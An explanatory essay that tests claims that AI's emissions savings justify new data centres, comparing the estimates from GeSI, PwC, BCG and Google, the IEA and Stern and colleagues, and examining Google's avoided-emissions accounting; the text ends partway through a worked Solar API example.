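# Does AI's promised climate benefit justify building more of it?

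## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, much of which still comes from burning coal and gas. The companies that build data centres, along with some researchers and officials, argue that AI helps the climate more than it harms it. Their argument comes in two versions. The *net-benefit claim* is that uses of AI cut more greenhouse gas emissions than AI's data centres cause. The *discovery claim* is that more capable AI will invent or speed up the technologies that solve climate change.

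Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser, global chair of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), made the net-benefit case in late 2023. In *AI could accelerate progress toward the world's climate goals. Here's how* (Brandt and Lesser, 2023), they wrote that AI "could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030" and that enabling AI through good policy "may prove one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today". Their figure comes from *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), which Google commissioned and co-wrote, as BCG discloses. The same report puts the emissions of cloud and other very large data centres at 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's total.

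The usual example of the discovery claim is *The Intelligence Age*, a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Altman predicted that "astounding triumphs" would eventually become commonplace, and listed "fixing the climate" first, ahead of a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" (reproduced in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Altman also argued for construction, writing that cheap, abundant computing "requires lots of energy and chips" (quoted in Fox Business, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*). In 2026, technology firms and investors were still racing to frame AI as key to solving the climate crisis, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

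### The steps of the argument

Brandt and Lesser did not write that their figure justifies new data centres. They asked governments to spread AI, to build it into industrial regulation and to help supply its computers with carbon-free power. Getting from a potential saving to a case for building takes more steps, and people who make the argument seldom write them all down. In full it runs:

1. Applications of AI can cut emissions by some amount, X.
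2. Businesses, governments and households will adopt those applications widely enough for X to happen.
3. The cuts would not have happened without AI.
4. AI's data centres emit less than X.
5. The cuts depend on the new data centres.
6. Therefore building the new data centres is justified.

Engineers can often check step 1 for a single building or wind farm. Step 2 is about people and money. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, surveyed energy companies about what keeps them from using more AI. The largest barrier was a lack of digital skills, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Step 3 matters because if a factory was already about to replace an inefficient boiler, little of the saving is due to software it bought that year.

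Step 5 is easy to skip, but without it the argument gives no reason to build more, because the first four steps could all be true of software that runs on computers already installed. Step 6 also involves a value judgement. Even if building more AI saves more emissions than it causes, whether it is justified depends partly on what else the money, land and electricity could have been used for.

The discovery claim has the same structure, but X is now the effect of an invention that nobody has made yet, so nobody can measure it. Step 2 becomes the question of whether anyone will build and pay for the invention once it exists. Step 5 looks more natural here than in the net-benefit version, because people like Altman expect the necessary capability to come from more computing power.

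Each premise can fail while the others hold, so the sections below test them separately. That takes some vocabulary.

### Data centres and the models that run in them

A data centre is one or more buildings full of servers, which are computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so the building also needs cooling. Operators track the electricity used for cooling, lighting and other overhead with *power usage effectiveness*, the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. Dannouni and colleagues give an average of 1.10 for Google's data centres in 2022 and 1.55 for the industry. This means that for every kilowatt-hour of computing, Google used another 0.10 kilowatt-hours on overhead, compared with an industry average of 0.55.

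IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that a typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest sites under construction in 2025 will use twenty times that. According to IEA figures, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while consumption at the AI-focused sites rose by 50%. Data centres also handle email, video streaming, banking and much else, so figures for data centres cover more than AI, and step 4 of the argument depends on which of the two someone has used. Dannouni and colleagues cited a 2022 estimate, made before the current boom, that machine learning made up about a quarter of the work in cloud and very large data centres.

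An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input (a question, a weather map) into an output (an answer, a forecast). In *training*, the developer runs huge quantities of examples through the model and adjusts the numbers after each batch to reduce errors. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Inference* is the use of the trained model. A developer trains a model once or a few times, but every request requires inference. Dannouni and colleagues put inference at 80% to 90% of AI computing in 2023.

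The electricity AI uses per request varies enormously. The IEA estimates that a simple text query now typically uses less than a television running for the same time, and that answering every conventional internet search with such a query would take under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' consumption. Generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request. So can *reasoning*, where a model works through a problem at length before it answers, and *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

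The word "AI" covers very different systems here. *Traditional AI* means smaller machine-learning systems built for one task, such as forecasting a wind farm's output or controlling a cooling plant. *Generative AI* means large models that produce text, code, images or video, including chatbots and agents. The border between them is not sharp (some weather models are large neural networks that do a single job), and "traditional" does not mean obsolete. A percentage saved "by AI" may include savings from either type. Dannouni and colleagues, for example, count four technologies as AI: advanced analytics, machine learning, deep learning and large language models. Their climate example for advanced analytics is software that adjusts a building's heating, cooling and lighting using sensor readings and weather forecasts. Their example for large language models is one that processes research papers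 and patents to find ideas for green technology.

### Units, and the size of the whole

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet. To add them up, climate scientists convert each gas into *carbon dioxide equivalent*, or CO2e, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a fixed period, usually a century. A tonne of methane counts as nearly 30 tonnes of CO2e. Reports give national and global totals in megatonnes (Mt, million tonnes) and gigatonnes (Gt, billion tonnes).

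Burning fuel released about 35 Gt of CO2 in 2024, by the estimate in IEA's *AI and climate change*, and the electricity that data centres used accounted for around 180 Mt. Other totals in common use are larger because they include more:

- Adding industrial processes and the flaring of gas brings energy-related CO2 to 38.4 Gt for 2025, in IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).
- Adding deforestation and other changes in land use to fossil CO2 gives 43.3 Gt, the projection for 2026 in Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).
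- Counting every greenhouse gas, including methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases, gives 58.4 Gt CO2e for 2025. That is the UN Environment Programme's figure, from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

Every percentage in the debate depends on which total is used. Data centres' 180 Mt is about 0.5% of the smallest of these totals and 0.3% of the largest. A promised 5% saving is 1.75 Gt of the smallest total and 2.9 Gt of the largest. Comparing AI's savings with its emissions is fair only if both are percentages of the same total or, better, both are given in tonnes.

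### Potential, estimated and measured savings

Three kinds of number circulate as "emissions saved by AI".

A *potential estimate* is a modelled figure for what AI could save if people adopted it widely, rather than a measure of what it has already saved. The 5% to 10% figure from Google and BCG is one example. Another is the IEA's calculation that well-documented uses of AI could save energy equal to 3% of global final consumption by 2035 "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome".

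A *company estimate* concerns a product that people already use. *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023) gives the example of Google Maps, which suggests routes with fewer hills and steadier speeds. Google estimated that this feature had helped prevent more than 2.4 Mt of CO2e in roughly its first two years. Companies call such savings *avoided emissions* or *enabled reductions*. Although people really made these journeys, the saving has to be calculated because it can't be measured directly.

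A *measured saving* comes from readings taken for the purpose. Suppose the operator of an office block lets an AI system run the cooling in alternate weeks, then compares the meter readings from the weeks with and without it. Both situations occurred, and anyone with the readings can check the result.

Outside an experiment of that sort, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the product. That estimate is the *counterfactual baseline*, and the same emissions readings can give different savings depending on which baseline is used. Take a building that emitted 100 tonnes last year and emits 90 this year under AI control. Measured against last year, the saving is 10 tonnes. If the owner would otherwise have fitted an ordinary programmable thermostat and cut emissions to 94 tonnes, AI saved 4. If a mild winter alone would have brought emissions down to 90, AI saved nothing.

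A baseline also explains how avoided emissions can increase while total emissions rise. The IEA calculates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided about 3 Gt of CO2 in 2025. Emissions from burning fuel still grew by around 185 Mt that year. The 3 Gt is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been if nobody had installed that equipment, so an avoided tonne can't be subtracted from the global total as if it had been removed from the air.

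Savings can also shrink through a *rebound effect*, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper or easier. The IEA's *Energy and AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which may use less energy per kilometre than cars with human drivers but could also draw passengers away from buses and trains.

### Two ways to count the emissions from electricity

Figures for data centres' emissions, the other side of the comparison, are also ambiguous. Most of these emissions occur at distant power stations, and companies count them by two methods. *Location-based* emissions are the electricity used multiplied by the average emissions per unit of electricity from the grid that supplied it. *Market-based* emissions take account of clean power that the company has bought on paper, either through a *power purchase agreement* (PPA), which is a long-term contract to buy a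 particular power plant's output, or through certificates that each represent a set amount of renewable electricity already generated.

Take a data centre that uses 1,000 million kilowatt-hours a year on a grid with the average emissions of the United States, 367 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour in 2022 by Dannouni and colleagues' figures. Its owner has contracts for 800 million kilowatt-hours of wind power. In simplified form:

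- Location-based: 1,000 million kWh × 367 g = 367,000 tonnes.
- Market-based: (1,000 − 800) million kWh × 367 g = 73,400 tonnes.

Both lines cover the same servers, wires and power stations. The wind farm may be in another region, and it may produce most of its power when the data centre is drawing on gas plants.

Supporters of market-based counting point out that contracts help finance clean power plants. By the end of 2022, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google had signed agreements for almost 50 gigawatts of clean capacity, about as much as all of Sweden's power plants can generate. Critics answer that the method hides the emissions caused by the electricity companies use. A February 2025 Project Syndicate commentary called certificates an accounting trick and urged governments to make the largest data-centre owners disclose location-based figures. Companies often publish both market-based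 and location-based figures, and a headline may use either.

A data centre's location affects its reported emissions as much under the location-based method as contracts do under the market-based method. On Norway's grid, at 29 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same site would report 29,000 tonnes even with no contracts. Some new sites barely use a grid. Developers in the United States who face long waits for a connection are planning *on-site gas*, which means gas-fired generators at the data centre that power it directly. A company has to report the emissions from its own generators as its own, and a contract with a wind farm does not reduce them under either method.

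## How the headline estimates of savings are built

The large figures for what AI could save are potential estimates, and most of them come from some version of one multiplication:

*saving = emissions within reach × cut where AI is in use × share of those emissions where AI is in use*

Suppose that heating and cooling the world's offices emits 1,000 Mt a year (an invented number), that AI control cuts this by 10% wherever it runs, and that by 2035 it runs in offices responsible for 40% of the total. The saving is 1,000 × 10% × 40%, or 40 Mt a year. Engineers can check the 10% against meters in real buildings, but the 40% is a guess about what landlords will do. Changing it to 100% would raise the saving to 100 Mt without any new evidence about AI.

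### What the digital industry promised for 2020

Estimates of this kind are older than the AI boom. In 2008 the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, an association of telecoms and technology companies, published *SMART 2020*, with analysis by the consultancy McKinsey. The report estimated that information and communication technology could save 7.8 Gt CO2e in 2020, which was 15% of the emissions it expected for that year and about five times the industry's own footprint. The largest savings would come from smarter electricity grids (about 2 Gt), buildings (1.7 Gt) and logistics (1.5 Gt). Grids, building controls and route planning are still standard examples in estimates for AI.

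If 7.8 Gt was 15% of the emissions GeSI expected in 2020, the target year, then it expected about 52 Gt without the savings and about 44 Gt with all of them. *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI* (Degot, Duranton and colleagues, 2021) put the world's emissions at about 53 Gt, close to what GeSI had expected without any savings.

Digital technology may still have saved some emissions. GeSI may have set its baseline too low, in which case faster growth elsewhere could be hiding real savings, and greenhouse gas inventories differ by a few gigatonnes. But a reader in 2008 who took the 7.8 Gt as a forecast of falling emissions would have been badly wrong.

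GeSI's next major estimate, published in 2015, was larger. *SMARTer2030* projected that digital technology would save 12 Gt by 2030, or 20% of the world's emissions, enough to hold them at their 2015 level. Emissions have since risen, to 58.4 Gt in 2025 by the UN Environment Programme's count.

### Two percentages for 2030

In 2019 the consultancy PwC, working with Microsoft, estimated the emissions savings from AI in particular, covering agriculture, energy, transport and water. It put the cut in global emissions at 1.5% to 4% by 2030, or 1 to 2.5 Gt, as summarised in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025).

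PwC used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations describing how industries, households and governments trade. The modeller changes an input, such as the fuel a haulier needs per delivery, and a computer recalculates prices and quantities until supply matches demand in every market. This can include effects that the simple multiplication misses. For instance, if hauliers need less fuel, fuel gets cheaper and somebody else may burn more of it.

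The modeller still has to supply the size of the change, though. If PwC's analysts assumed that AI would make farms and power stations a certain amount more efficient by 2030, the model calculated the effects of that assumption across the economy but could not test it. Stern and colleagues object that neither the PwC study nor the later one from BCG and Google was peer reviewed or disclosed its full method, and that companies that sell AI were behind both. They also doubt that economy-wide models can handle changes in whole social systems.

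In their 2023 report for Google, Dannouni and colleagues cited the PwC work to support their own higher estimate. They gave PwC's result as 4% and left out the 1.5%.

PwC and BCG also measured their percentages against different totals. BCG used the 53 Gt emitted in 2021, so its 5% to 10% comes to 2.6 to 5.3 Gt. PwC's 1 to 2.5 Gt equals 1.5% to 4% only if the world emits between 60 and 70 Gt in 2030, so its baseline was evidently a future with higher emissions. In tonnes, the top of PwC's range is just below the bottom of BCG's.

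### Where the 5% to 10% came from

Dannouni and colleagues took the 5% to 10% figure from "a 2021 BCG study". That study is a short article by Degot and colleagues that urges companies to use AI to cut carbon and costs. Its only support for the figure is one sentence, which begins "In our experience with clients", puts the reduction from using AI at 5% to 10%, and converts this to 2.6 to 5.3 Gt "if AI were applied to all emissions". Degot and colleagues do not say how many clients they had in mind, how the reductions were measured, or against what baseline.

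In the multiplication above, BCG took all 53 Gt as within reach and set the share where AI is in use to 100%. The 53 Gt includes emissions from cattle, rice paddies, forest clearance and home boilers. BCG's clients, however, are mostly large companies, which Degot and colleagues describe as especially well placed to benefit from AI because they have huge data sets. These companies' results are therefore a poor guide to how much AI would cut emissions from a smallholder's herd.

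The article does describe two clients in detail, and both fall short of the range:

- A steelmaker installed AI process controls over six months, using readings from thousands of sensors, and cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. It also saved $40 million. BCG noted that this company had already made its operations much more efficient, and calculated that the steel industry as a whole could achieve 5% to 10%.
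- A European oil and gas company used machine learning to predict equipment failures and emissions a few hours ahead. Its emissions fell by 1% to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Those numbers imply a starting point of only about 360,000 tonnes, so the percentage presumably refers to one site or business unit.

If 1% to 3% were typical, the same calculation for the whole world would give 0.5 to 1.6 Gt. This shows how much the estimate depends on a percentage for which BCG published no data. The new range is no better an estimate, since two clients are no more representative than an unknown number.

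The claim became firmer as people repeated it. Degot and colleagues attached no date to the 5% to 10%, though their article mentions 2030 in a separate estimate of what AI could be worth to companies in revenue and cost savings. Dannouni and colleagues added "by 2030" and described the source as an estimate for "currently proven" uses of AI. Their summary, which BCG repeats on its website, was more guarded, saying that AI could "unlock insights that could help mitigate" that share of emissions. About a month later, Brandt and Lesser wrote that AI itself "could mitigate" it. Google's representatives have introduced the figure with the words "research shows".

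In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) traced this chain and found that Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in a policy roadmap aimed at the European Union. The BCG texts support his account. Google responded to his report in general terms, with a spokesperson saying in a February 2026 Guardian article, partly reproduced in a forum post headed *AI Greenwashing*, that the company's estimates of emissions reductions rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". That may describe how Google calculates savings from its own products, but it doesn't answer the objection that the 5% to 10% figure began as a consultancy's impression of its clients.

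Dannouni and colleagues also cited a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which companies that had used AI for climate purposes reported cutting greenhouse gases by 11.3% to 14.3%, depending on the sector. Those companies had chosen to use AI and were judging their own results, so the survey can't show what other companies would achieve. They also cited a BCG survey of executives' opinions, in which 87% of those responsible for climate or AI thought AI would help with climate problems.

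In a note to their report, Dannouni and colleagues say that their estimate of 5% to 10% includes avoided emissions, such as when a developing country grows its economy along a cleaner path than it would otherwise have taken. The full saving could therefore be achieved even while total global emissions rose.

### The IEA's adoption case

In its Widespread Adoption Case, published in April 2025, the IEA estimated that if existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings spread widely, they would cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035. The estimate excludes any breakthrough discoveries that AI might help make before then.

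The savings it assumes for each use are modest:

- Better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning saves around 10% of a building's energy, in buildings that already have an electronic management system.
- Better choice of routes and smoother driving make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient.
- Adjusting the mix of fuels in a cement kiln improves its energy efficiency by more than 2%.

Road freight shows how a large saving per vehicle becomes a smaller one for a sector. According to the IEA, autonomous trucks have shown fuel savings of 10% to 20%, and eco-driving software, which coaches drivers to accelerate and brake gently, saves 2% to 10%. In the Widespread Adoption Case, road freight as a whole saves about 4%, or a little over 1.5 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 TWh). To achieve this alone, autonomous trucks would have to replace trucks that account for between a fifth and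 two-fifths of the sector's fuel use by 2035. Eco-driving would provide part of the saving, but many fleets would still have to change how they operate within ten years.

Two members of the agency's staff wrote in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that the industrial savings would exceed Mexico's current energy use, and that the transport savings would equal the energy consumption of 120 million cars.

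A second figure from the same report may not match the 1,400 Mt saving. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quoted the IEA as saying that broad use of existing AI would cut emissions by the equivalent of "around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035". A saving of 1,400 Mt is 5% only if energy-related emissions fall to 28 Gt by 2035, and it is 4% of the 35 Gt from burning fuel in 2024. The 5% most likely also counts savings outside the three end-use sectors, such as those from more efficient power stations and faster repair of methane leaks at oil and gas sites.

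The sectoral percentages in this estimate are better supported than the assumption about adoption. The IEA writes that "there is currently no momentum" to guarantee that these applications will spread, and warns that without the right conditions their combined effect even in 2035 "could be marginal". It also warns that rebound effects could cancel the savings. The 1,400 Mt is therefore an estimate of the savings if adoption happens, which some news stories and company reports wrongly present as what AI is expected to do.

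Joshi points out that the report's peer reviewers included people from Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. Their affiliations are relevant, but it would be odd for an agency to write about data centres without consulting the companies that run them, and the warning about adoption was still in the report after the review.

A year later the IEA put the potential savings at over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, the 3% of global final consumption already mentioned. How much CO2 this would avoid depends on whether the energy saved would have come from coal, gas or wind. The estimate still assumes that the barriers are overcome first. Besides the lack of digital skills, energy companies told the agency about fragmented data and concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Much of the equipment that AI would control has no digital connection. Policies that make electricity data openly available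 cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and less than half of energy demand falls under any policy framework meant to encourage AI in the energy sector.

### Modelling adoption

Stern and colleagues tried to model the step that BCG skipped and the IEA assumed. Nicholas Stern chairs the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics (LSE), and several of his co-authors work at Systemiq, a consultancy. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt CO2e a year by 2035 in just three sectors (power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles). This is the largest of the recent estimates in tonnes.

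They begin with the observation that new technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly once they reach a mass market, then slowly again as the last customers come round. Stern and colleagues drew such a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies. To decide how far along the curve a product will be in 2035, they proceed as follows:

1. They rate the product on affordability (its price against the alternatives), attractiveness (how well it performs and how much people like it) and accessibility (how easily people can get it). Each rating is one of five colours, from dark red, worth −2, to dark green, worth +2.
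2. They give the three ratings fixed weights for each sector. An optimisation program, starting from the ratings for 2023, finds a set of workable weightings. From these the researchers pick the one that gives most weight to whatever experts consider decisive in that sector, which for power is affordability.
3. They compute a weighted "maturity score" for all 125 possible combinations of ratings (five colours for each of three conditions) and match every score to a point on the curve, which gives a market share.
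4. They judge what the ratings will be in 2035 under business as usual, and again with AI. The difference between the two market shares is AI's effect on adoption.

An invented example shows how AI enters the estimate. Suppose a plant-based burger rates yellow (0) for affordability, which has a weight of 0.5, red (−1) for attractiveness, weighted 0.3, and green (+1) for accessibility, weighted 0.2. Its score is 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, which on this sector's curve might mean 10% of the market. The researchers then assume that AI will find proteins with a better taste and texture, so they change attractiveness from red to green. This raises the score to 0.5 and might raise the market share to 25%. The curve and the weights are based on some history and expert opinion, but the change from red to green, which produces the whole effect, is the researchers' judgement about what AI will achieve.

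This is more transparent than asking readers to trust a consultancy's experience, because critics can at least dispute particular ratings. But outsiders can't easily rerun the calculation. The paper was peer reviewed, but Systemiq holds the data and releases them only on request, citing their sensitivity. Stern and colleagues' complaint that earlier studies withheld details therefore applies in part to their own study.

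AI's effect on adoption is only one component. In power and transport, the researchers also estimate how much more use AI could get out of each solar panel, wind turbine or car. The sum runs:

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (Gt CO2e a year) | What AI has to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | More electricity from each unit of solar and wind capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Tastier and, in the upper scenario, much cheaper substitutes |
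| Light road vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | More shared journeys, and faster uptake of electric cars |
| Total | 3.2 to 5.4 | |

Meat and dairy account for nearly all of the spread between the low and high totals. Under business as usual, alternative proteins reach roughly 8% to 14% of the market by 2035. With AI they reach 18% to 33%, and in a "highly ambitious" scenario 27% to 50%. The highly ambitious scenario requires substitutes to match the price of meat and dairy in every category, which they don't yet do. This part of the estimate is closer to the discovery claim than to the net-benefit claim, because the savings attributed to AI depend on inventions that food scientists have yet to make and shoppers have yet to accept.

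The vehicle figure also depends partly on AI discovering new materials. About 0.4 Gt comes from car-pooling and shared vehicles, which reduce the distance people drive. Another 0.2 Gt comes from electric cars, whose adoption rate rises by 25 to 28 percentage points, partly because AI finds cheaper battery materials and partly because it picks better places for chargers. Stern and colleagues say their model covers AI in its current form. That is true of the software, but new battery materials would be a breakthrough, and the IEA and BCG both left breakthroughs out of their totals. The 5.4 Gt figure is therefore not directly comparable with the IEA's 1.4 Gt. It also includes methane from livestock, whereas the IEA's figure counts only CO2.

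Stern and colleagues think their estimate of the savings may be too low. It covers only some sectors, leaving out industry and buildings among others, and it excludes any help AI might give to investors or to governments designing climate policy. It also omits rebound effects, which could raise or lower the savings. In LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, Stern warned that without active public policy, the commercial incentives to use AI to cut emissions "may be weak".

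### Testing the figure for solar and wind

The power sector's 1.8 Gt makes up more than half of the low total and a third of the high one. This figure depends on AI raising the load factor of solar and wind by up to 20%. A *load factor* is the electricity a plant generates in a year, divided by what it would generate if it ran at full power all year. A 20% increase would raise a wind farm's load factor from 30% to 36%, or a solar farm's from 15% to 18%.

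Most of the gap between those numbers and 100% is due to night, cloud and calm air, and software can't change any of these. It can help with *curtailment*, which is when a grid operator tells a wind or solar farm to cut its output because the grid has no use for the power or no room on its lines. Better forecasts let operators plan around such moments. The gain from ending curtailment is simple to work out. If operators throw away a share *c* of what the plants could have produced, then using all of it raises output by

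*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

For the gain to be 20%, the worldwide curtailment rate *c* would have to be one-sixth, or nearly 17%, and AI would have to eliminate all curtailment.

Actual curtailment rates are mostly far lower. In 2023 IEA analysts put them at 1.5% to 4% in most large renewables markets. Rates have since risen in some of these markets, and regions with congested power lines lose considerably more. At a 4% rate, ending all curtailment would add 4.2% to output. If the savings shrink in proportion, AI's contribution in the power sector falls from 1.8 Gt to about 0.4 Gt.

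*The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* reports an IEA figure that using 1% more renewable power would cut emissions by 120 Mt in 2035. At that rate, a 4.2% gain would save about 0.5 Gt and a 20% gain would save 2.4 Gt. Stern and colleagues get 1.8 Gt from a 20% gain, so their conversion from electricity to tonnes is reasonable, even a little conservative. The problem is the 20% gain they assume. Replacing their 1.8 Gt for power with 0.4 to 0.5 Gt lowers their total to between 1.8 and 4.1 Gt.

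Two arguments give some support to a higher number, but neither brings it close to 20%. First, curtailment may well grow by 2035, as solar and wind take a larger share of the grid and more often produce power that nobody can use. If curtailment reached 10%, ending it would add 11% to output, which is worth about 1 Gt on Stern and colleagues' figures. Second, AI can raise output in other ways, such as by predicting faults so that turbines spend less time out of service.

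Forecasting can't end curtailment by itself either. The IEA describes AI as minimising it "in conjunction with demand shifting or storage". When a solar farm makes more power at noon than the region can use, a perfect forecast lets the operator know in advance. Using the surplus still requires a battery, a power line to the next region, or a factory that will run at noon, so part of the saving should be credited to these.

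Stern and colleagues also mention a DeepMind project that increased the value of wind energy by 20%. That figure measures what the electricity was worth, so it is not evidence that turbines could generate a fifth more.

### What the 36% refers to

Another figure from the same paper is repeated more often than its definition. Stern and colleagues write that the AI savings would move the world "36% closer" to an ambitious path for cutting emissions. They compare two projections of 2035 emissions from their three sectors. The business-as-usual projection already assumes that governments keep the climate pledges they have announced. The other falls much more steeply, and is based on the IEA's net-zero scenario for power and vehicles and on a UN target for meat and dairy. By their estimate, AI would close 36% of the gap between the two. If the gap were 12 Gt, for example, AI would save 4.3 Gt,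 the middle of their range.

Joshi's report wrongly presents this as a claim that AI would bring about "a 36% reduction in measured global emissions". The world emitted 58.4 Gt in 2025, so a 36% cut would be 21 Gt, about four times the highest figure in Stern and colleagues' paper. Their range of 3.2 to 5.4 Gt is between 5% and 9% of the 2025 total. That is close to the percentage BCG took from its experience with clients, but the two methods have so little in common that the similarity doesn't confirm either estimate.

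### The estimates side by side

All the savings below are potential estimates. None subtracts the emissions of data centres.

| Estimate | Saving | Method | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeSI, 2008 and 2015 (all digital technology) | 7.8 Gt CO2e in 2020; 12 Gt in 2030 | Adds up potential savings by sector | That potential savings would show up as lower emissions |
| PwC and Microsoft, 2019 | 1.5% to 4% of global emissions by 2030 (1 to 2.5 Gt) | Model of the whole economy, with AI in four sectors | How much more efficient AI makes each sector, which the modellers supply |
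| BCG and Google, 2023 (Dannouni and colleagues, from Degot and colleagues) | 5% to 10% of global emissions by 2030 (2.6 to 5.3 Gt) | Experience with clients, multiplied by all emissions | That every source of emissions responds like a BCG client |
| IEA, 2025 | 1.4 Gt CO2 in 2035 | Savings from existing uses, spread across industry, transport and buildings | Widespread adoption, for which the IEA sees no momentum |
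| Stern and colleagues, 2025 | 3.2 to 5.4 Gt CO2e a year by 2035 | Adoption curves and efficiency gains in three sectors | A 20% higher load factor for solar and wind; cheap, appealing substitutes for meat |

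## How companies count the emissions their products avoid

Besides estimating potential savings, companies publish figures for the emissions they believe their products have already avoided. According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), nine of its products helped others cut their emissions by 41 Mt CO2e in 2025. For 2024, the company claimed 26 Mt from five products.

Google aims to help others cut their emissions by a total of 1 Gt a year by 2030. It originally planned to do this with more than 500 cities and local governments (Google, 2020), but has since included individuals and other partners. To get from 41 Mt to 1 Gt in five years, the total would have to nearly double every year.

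### From a product to a number of tonnes

A company that wants such a figure goes through five steps:

1. It chooses a counterfactual baseline.
2. It estimates how much people used the product, and how much fuel or electricity this saved compared with the baseline.
3. It converts the saving to tonnes with an *emission factor*, which is the emissions per litre of fuel or per kilowatt-hour.
4. It decides how much of the credit belongs to the product, since the customer and other companies also contributed.
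5. It adds up the results for all its products.

Suppose a map app suggests a route that saves a tenth of a litre of petrol, and drivers follow the suggestion 50 million times. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of CO2, so the saving is 11,500 tonnes. But if a third of those drivers would have taken that route anyway, the saving is only about 7,700 tonnes.

According to Google's *AI for sustainability*, the baseline for the real Google Maps feature is the fuel that Google's model predicts the driver would have used on the fastest route. This is reasonable because it compares two routes for the same journey, but it still credits Google with the fuel saved by drivers who already knew the better route.

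Companies also choose which emission factor to use for electricity. Google mostly uses *marginal* rates, which are the emission rates of the power plants that would reduce their output if people used slightly less electricity. Those plants often burn gas or coal, so a marginal rate is often higher than the grid's average.

### What Google's total consists of

Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) has a figure for each of the five products in the 2024 total:

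| Product | Saving in 2024 (Mt CO2e) | How Google calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Pro (maps and satellite images) | 15 | Output of US solar and onshore wind plants built by developers that Google interviewed |
| Nest thermostats | 8.4 | Average savings from US and UK studies, applied to Nest thermostats worldwide |
| Fuel-efficient routing | 2.7 | Predicted fuel use on the fastest route, minus fuel use on the suggested one |
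| Solar API (rooftop mapping) | 0.6 | Output of US rooftop panels installed after someone looked up the building |
| Green Light (traffic signals) | 0.003 | Savings at a sample of junctions, applied to all junctions where cities changed the timing |

More than half of the total comes from Google Earth Pro. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, by five Google executives (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), lists it among the company's "AI products and features". But Google (2025) described wind and solar developers using the program for old satellite images, elevation profiles and files that colleagues can share, none of which requires AI.

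Google estimated the emissions avoided in 2024 by the output of all the solar and onshore wind plants that the developers it interviewed had built since 2020. Google says it may weight a result "in certain cases" by how much its tool contributed, but the steps it describes for this product include no such weighting. Without it, the baseline is a world in which the plants don't exist. An engineer at the developer Invenergy told Google that his firm uses the program because "it is ubiquitous and all engineering firms have it". If Google withdrew it, those firms would presumably buy other mapping software and keep building wind farms.

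Four of the nine products make up a small part of the 2025 total. Google credits routing with just over 3 Mt, the Solar API with 1.3 Mt, Green Light with 13,000 tonnes, and a system that helps pilots avoid forming contrails with 3,000 tonnes. The other five account for nearly 37 Mt. They are Google Earth, Nest and three that Google did not count in 2024: Ignite Energy Access (an off-grid solar company), alternative route suggestions, and Waymo, the self-driving taxi service owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

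Google says its Nest thermostats had saved 190 TWh by the end of 2025, up from 162 TWh a year earlier. At the emission factor implied by the 2024 figures, the extra 28 TWh comes to about 9.4 Mt of avoided emissions, roughly 1 Mt more than in 2024. Google Earth and the three newly counted products must therefore together account for about 12 Mt of the increase in Google's total.

Some of that increase may reflect changes in counting. In 2025 Google planned to interview more wind and solar developers, and each additional developer could add several years' worth of existing plants to the total. The Solar API's figure more than doubled, but the 2025 figure covers installations since 2020, while the 2024 figure went back only to 2022. Panels installed in 2020 were therefore counted as new savings in 2025.

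### The Solar API, step by step

An API is a connection through which one company's software requests data from another's. Google's Solar API supplies the size, slope and shading of a roof, so that an installer can design a solar array and quote a price without visiting the house. Google (2025) set out how it estimates the emissions this saves. The numbers below are invented, but they lead to Google's published result:

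1. Count the buildings that someone looked up through the API and that received a solar permit shortly afterwards: 100,000 in a year.
2. Multiply by the electricity that an average installation generates: 100,000 × 8,000 kWh = 800 million kWh a year.
3. Multiply by the emissions of the power that the panels displace: 800 million kWh × 0.3 kg = 240,000 tonnes a year.
4. Multiply by the panels' expected life of 25 years: 6 Mt.

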